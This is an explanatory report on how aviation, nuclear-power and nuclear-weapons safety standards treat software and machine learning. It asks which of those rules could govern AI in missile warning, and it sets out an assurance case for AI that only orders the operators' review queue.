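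Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the records of individual parts. That doesn't work for a software bug, which can stop every computer running the same program at once. The FAA classes a bug as an "error", which may cause a failure but isn't one. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, says in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

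Aviation regulates how developers write and check their software. The main standard, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. It isn't mandatory in Europe, but developers who use another method must show that it is equally safe, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A safety assessment of the whole system determines which of five levels the software must meet.

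| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the whole system | Objectives for the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor, with slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
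| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

The third column doesn't give a failure rate for the software. Level A software has met 71 objectives, such as tracing every piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C gives no guidance on using statistical models of software reliability because its committee didn't trust the models' results.

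*Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record doesn't cover cases in which the software met its specification but the specification was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, flight control software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The main software mistake was in the specification, which allowed the software to act on data from a single sensor.

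### Standards for machine learning

DO-178C is a poor fit for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, gives two reasons. First, a neural network's behavior comes from millions of numbers that no one can trace to a requirement. Second, the usual measure of test coverage, which shows how much of the code the tests have run, becomes meaningless because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

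A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has been working on a replacement since 2019. The draft, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, adds a second cycle of development and checking for the training data and the model. It then requires developers to show that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's own computer. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on what to require at A or B.

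The table shows the status of these documents near the end of 2026.

| Document | Status | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Levels C and D |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, with no machine learning at levels A or B for now |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed August 12 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
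| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Published November 2025, comments closed March 2026 | AI that assists people or works with them |

The joint standard is late. The committee's slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication date of June 2026. The December date comes from the committee's web page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), which still listed the standard as a draft in late October. EASA's rules are not final either. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

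EASA excludes machine learning from levels A and B partly because it has no accepted way for developers to show they have met some of the hardest objectives. One of these requires a numerical limit on how much worse a model will perform on new data than on its training data. Missile warning would need the same kind of limit for a nuclear attack, for which there are no real data.

The FAA approves machine learning case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify, at level D, a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on how well the finished model works. It wants developers to state the model's expected error and their statistical confidence in it. This approach would suit missile warning better than a pure process standard, but it would require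 testers to measure very rare errors, and DO-178C was designed to avoid the need for such measurements.

### Nuclear power and diverse backups

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, sets numerical failure limits for safety functions. At the highest of its four levels, equipment that acts only in an emergency may fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies. For software, the standard mostly recommends development techniques, much as DO-178C does. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important safety functions in nuclear power plants, such as shutting down the reactor, and also focuses on the development process.

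Nuclear regulators limit how reliable a plant's owner can claim software is, however good the test results. A related standard, IEC 61226, suggests a limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that relies on software, even if the developers followed the strictest rules. If a plant needs a lower failure rate, it usually adds a backup that works differently. At Sizewell B in England, a computer-based system can shut down the reactor, and so can a second system that uses magnetic logic and no software.

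That arrangement works because a needless shutdown is nearly always safer than a missed emergency. Suppose two independent systems each miss 1 emergency in 1,000 and each shut the reactor down needlessly once every ten years. If either can act alone, together they miss 1 emergency in a million, and needless shutdowns rise to one every five years. The extra shutdowns cost the owner some money, but the public is much safer.

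A missile warning system has no safe fallback equivalent to a shutdown. With two sensors, letting either one report an attack alone would increase false alarms, while requiring both to agree would increase missed detections.

The "safe failure fraction" in IEC 61508 could be misleading if applied to missile warning. It is the share of failures that either leave the equipment in a safe state or trigger a diagnostic alarm. A unit with 90 needless shutdowns and 10 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours scores 90 percent. With 990 needless shutdowns, it would score 99 percent. If an engineer counted a warning system's false alarms as safe failures, more false alarms would raise its score.

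Aviation is a closer match because flight controls can't switch off in midair. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts loss of function, malfunction and unintended function as failures. A false alarm would be an unintended function, and a missed detection a loss of function.

### Rules written for nuclear weapons

The US nuclear surety program is meant to prevent accidental detonation and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Under its traditional limits, the chance that a weapon detonates by accident must be below 1 in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below 1 in a million in an accident such as a fire. Engineers demonstrate this through the weapon's design rather than by testing huge numbers of weapons. They use switches that close only on a signal very unlikely to occur by chance, and parts that fail early in a fire and leave the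 weapon inert. These methods, like a reactor shutdown, depend on having a safe state.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last reissued in January 2023 as far as the public record shows, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no maximum error rate. It covers weapons that select and attack targets, which software that sorts satellite tracks does not do.

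US law also leaves warning software largely unregulated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. That principle covers what happens after a president decides, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment could still satisfy it. Strategic Command's 2025 promise to Congress also covers actions that inform the decision, but it isn't law.

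The memo proposes a common framework for judging the risks of AI in nuclear command. Testers would measure how often a model produces made-up information, using realistic and possibly classified data. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would implement the framework. These tests are sensible but mainly address generative AI, and the memo sets no passing scores. It also states that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, but it doesn't name any.

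Soviet designers set perhaps the most ambitious target. According to Podvig, they wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. He cites a 2002 interview and gives no number. Asteroids about a kilometer wide hit the Earth roughly every 500,000 years, and asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit roughly every 100 million years, so the target could vary by a factor of 200 depending on what counts as large.

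No test could show that a system meets even the easier version, because that would take 1.5 million years without a failure. The designers could rely on physical barriers instead, since the Soviet launch system could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The asteroid criterion also covered only *unauthorized* launches, so it would not have applied if leaders had ordered a launch because of a false alarm.

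### What missile warning could borrow

The FAA's rule on shared faults may be the most useful one to borrow. The FAA assumes that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and does not allow any such failure to be catastrophic. It also counts several failures as one unless developers can show that they are independent. Under this rule, agreement between infrared and radar would count as one piece of evidence until developers showed that the two shared no model, training labels or computer. The faulty chip of 1980 would also have been an obvious problem, because that one part could send false attack messages to several command posts.

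Aircraft designers can also use software assured to a lower level if an independent part of the system can prevent the catastrophe. A learned infrared classifier might then qualify for level C, with a conventional radar check at level A. Requiring both to agree would help with false alarms, but the system would still miss any attack the classifier missed unless the radar could also raise the alarm by itself.

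Requirements are harder to write for machine learning than for conventional software. A developer can write "display the number of missiles in the message" and check conventional code against it, but "recognize a missile" is not specific enough to check code against in the same way. A rule such as "report any hot object that rises for ten seconds" would include space launches and might exclude a dim missile. Engineers use machine learning for this task largely because they cannot write a complete rule.

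A requirement could specify performance, for example that the software detect 99 percent of launches of listed missile types within 30 seconds, unless the sun is within a certain angle of the sensor's view. Testers can check that with recordings, but only for the listed types and conditions. A requirement to "recognize an attack" is harder to test, because a recording of the plume doesn't show why somebody launched the missile.

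Mathematical proof can replace some testing. DO-178C already has a supplement on it, and AI has made computer-checkable proofs much less work to produce. Developers could prove that a line-check message can never have the format of an attack warning, or that data marked as a test can never reach the live display. These guarantees would be valuable because most of the serious alarms of 1978 to 1995 did not come from misreading a sensor. They would still depend on assumptions outside the proof, such as that the hardware works and that someone marked the test data correctly.

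A proof about a neural network might show that changing every pixel of an image by up to 1 percent doesn't change the label, but not that the label is right. AI can draft a specification, but a proof checker can't check whether the draft describes what officials wanted. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Proof, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each covered only some of the objectives.

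### A case for AI that only sorts the queue

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, describes it as connecting claims to evidence, assumptions and reasoning. A report published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends considering the whole system before analyzing the hazards of its AI component, so the main claim in a missile warning assurance case should be about the warning center as a whole.

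If the AI only suggests the order in which operators review candidate events, the main claim is that the center's false alarm and missed-detection rates would be no worse than they are now, within an agreed margin. The table shows what would have to be true for this claim to hold, and what happens if the same AI issues attack assessments.

| Claim | Evidence if the AI sorts the queue | If the AI issues attack assessments |
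| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI cannot delete or change an event | Proof, plus a comparison of what enters and leaves the queue | Still provable, but the assessment can be wrong even if the event data are intact |
| A person judges every event in time | Timing tests with simulated barrages | Fails if commanders act before anyone checks the sensor data |
| Crews judge low-ranked events as well as before | Exercises with launches hidden low in the queue | Harder to show, because crews must overrule a stated conclusion |
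| The ranking never reaches commanders | Proof and tests of the message software | Fails, because informing commanders is the purpose |
| If the AI stops, crews return to order of arrival | Tests that switch it off during a barrage | Fails, because neither "attack" nor "no attack" is a safe substitute |
| Acceptable safety does not require a very low AI error rate | Follows from the other claims | Fails, so developers must prove both error rates |

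Developers could support the claim about timing by having operators take every second event in order of arrival rather than by the AI's ranking. No event could then wait more than about twice as long as it would without the AI. With one operator and ten seconds per review, the sixth event in line would be finished within two minutes instead of one. That extra minute could be too much for a submarine-launched missile. If operators took three of every four events in order of arrival, the sixth event would be finished within 80 seconds. These limits hold however badly the AI ranks the events, and a computer can check the proof.

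The claim about how well crews judge low-ranked events is probably the weakest. Automation bias could lead crews to neglect the bottom of the list, and the ranking would then work like an assessment. To test this, evaluators could hide recordings of real launches among the low-ranked events. If crews caught all of 300 such launches, that would show a miss rate below about 1 percent for similar launches under exercise conditions.

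In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output without checking. The queue software would meet the first condition only as long as crews actually reviewed every event. Northrop Grumman's filter would not meet it, because the filter removes tracks before an operator sees them.

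If all the claims held, a failure of the queue software would slightly increase the crew's workload, which aviation classes as a minor effect, so level D would apply. If a bad ranking could significantly delay a real warning, level C would be more appropriate. The first edition of the joint standard should cover both levels. An AI that issues attack assessments could contribute to a nuclear war, so it would belong at level A, for which the committee has no agreed guidance and EASA won't yet accept machine learning.

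None of these standards binds the Pentagon, but without revealing an error rate, it could disclose which one it used for each learned part of the warning system, what it assumed was the worst effect of a failure, and who approved the result. For software that sorts the queue crews review, an independent team could try to disprove the assurance case by overloading the queue, switching off the AI during a barrage, and placing launches at the bottom of the list. If crews missed no more of those launches than when they worked in order of arrival, and warnings arrived within the agreed time limit, there would be a good case for using AI to sort the queue, though not for other uses.
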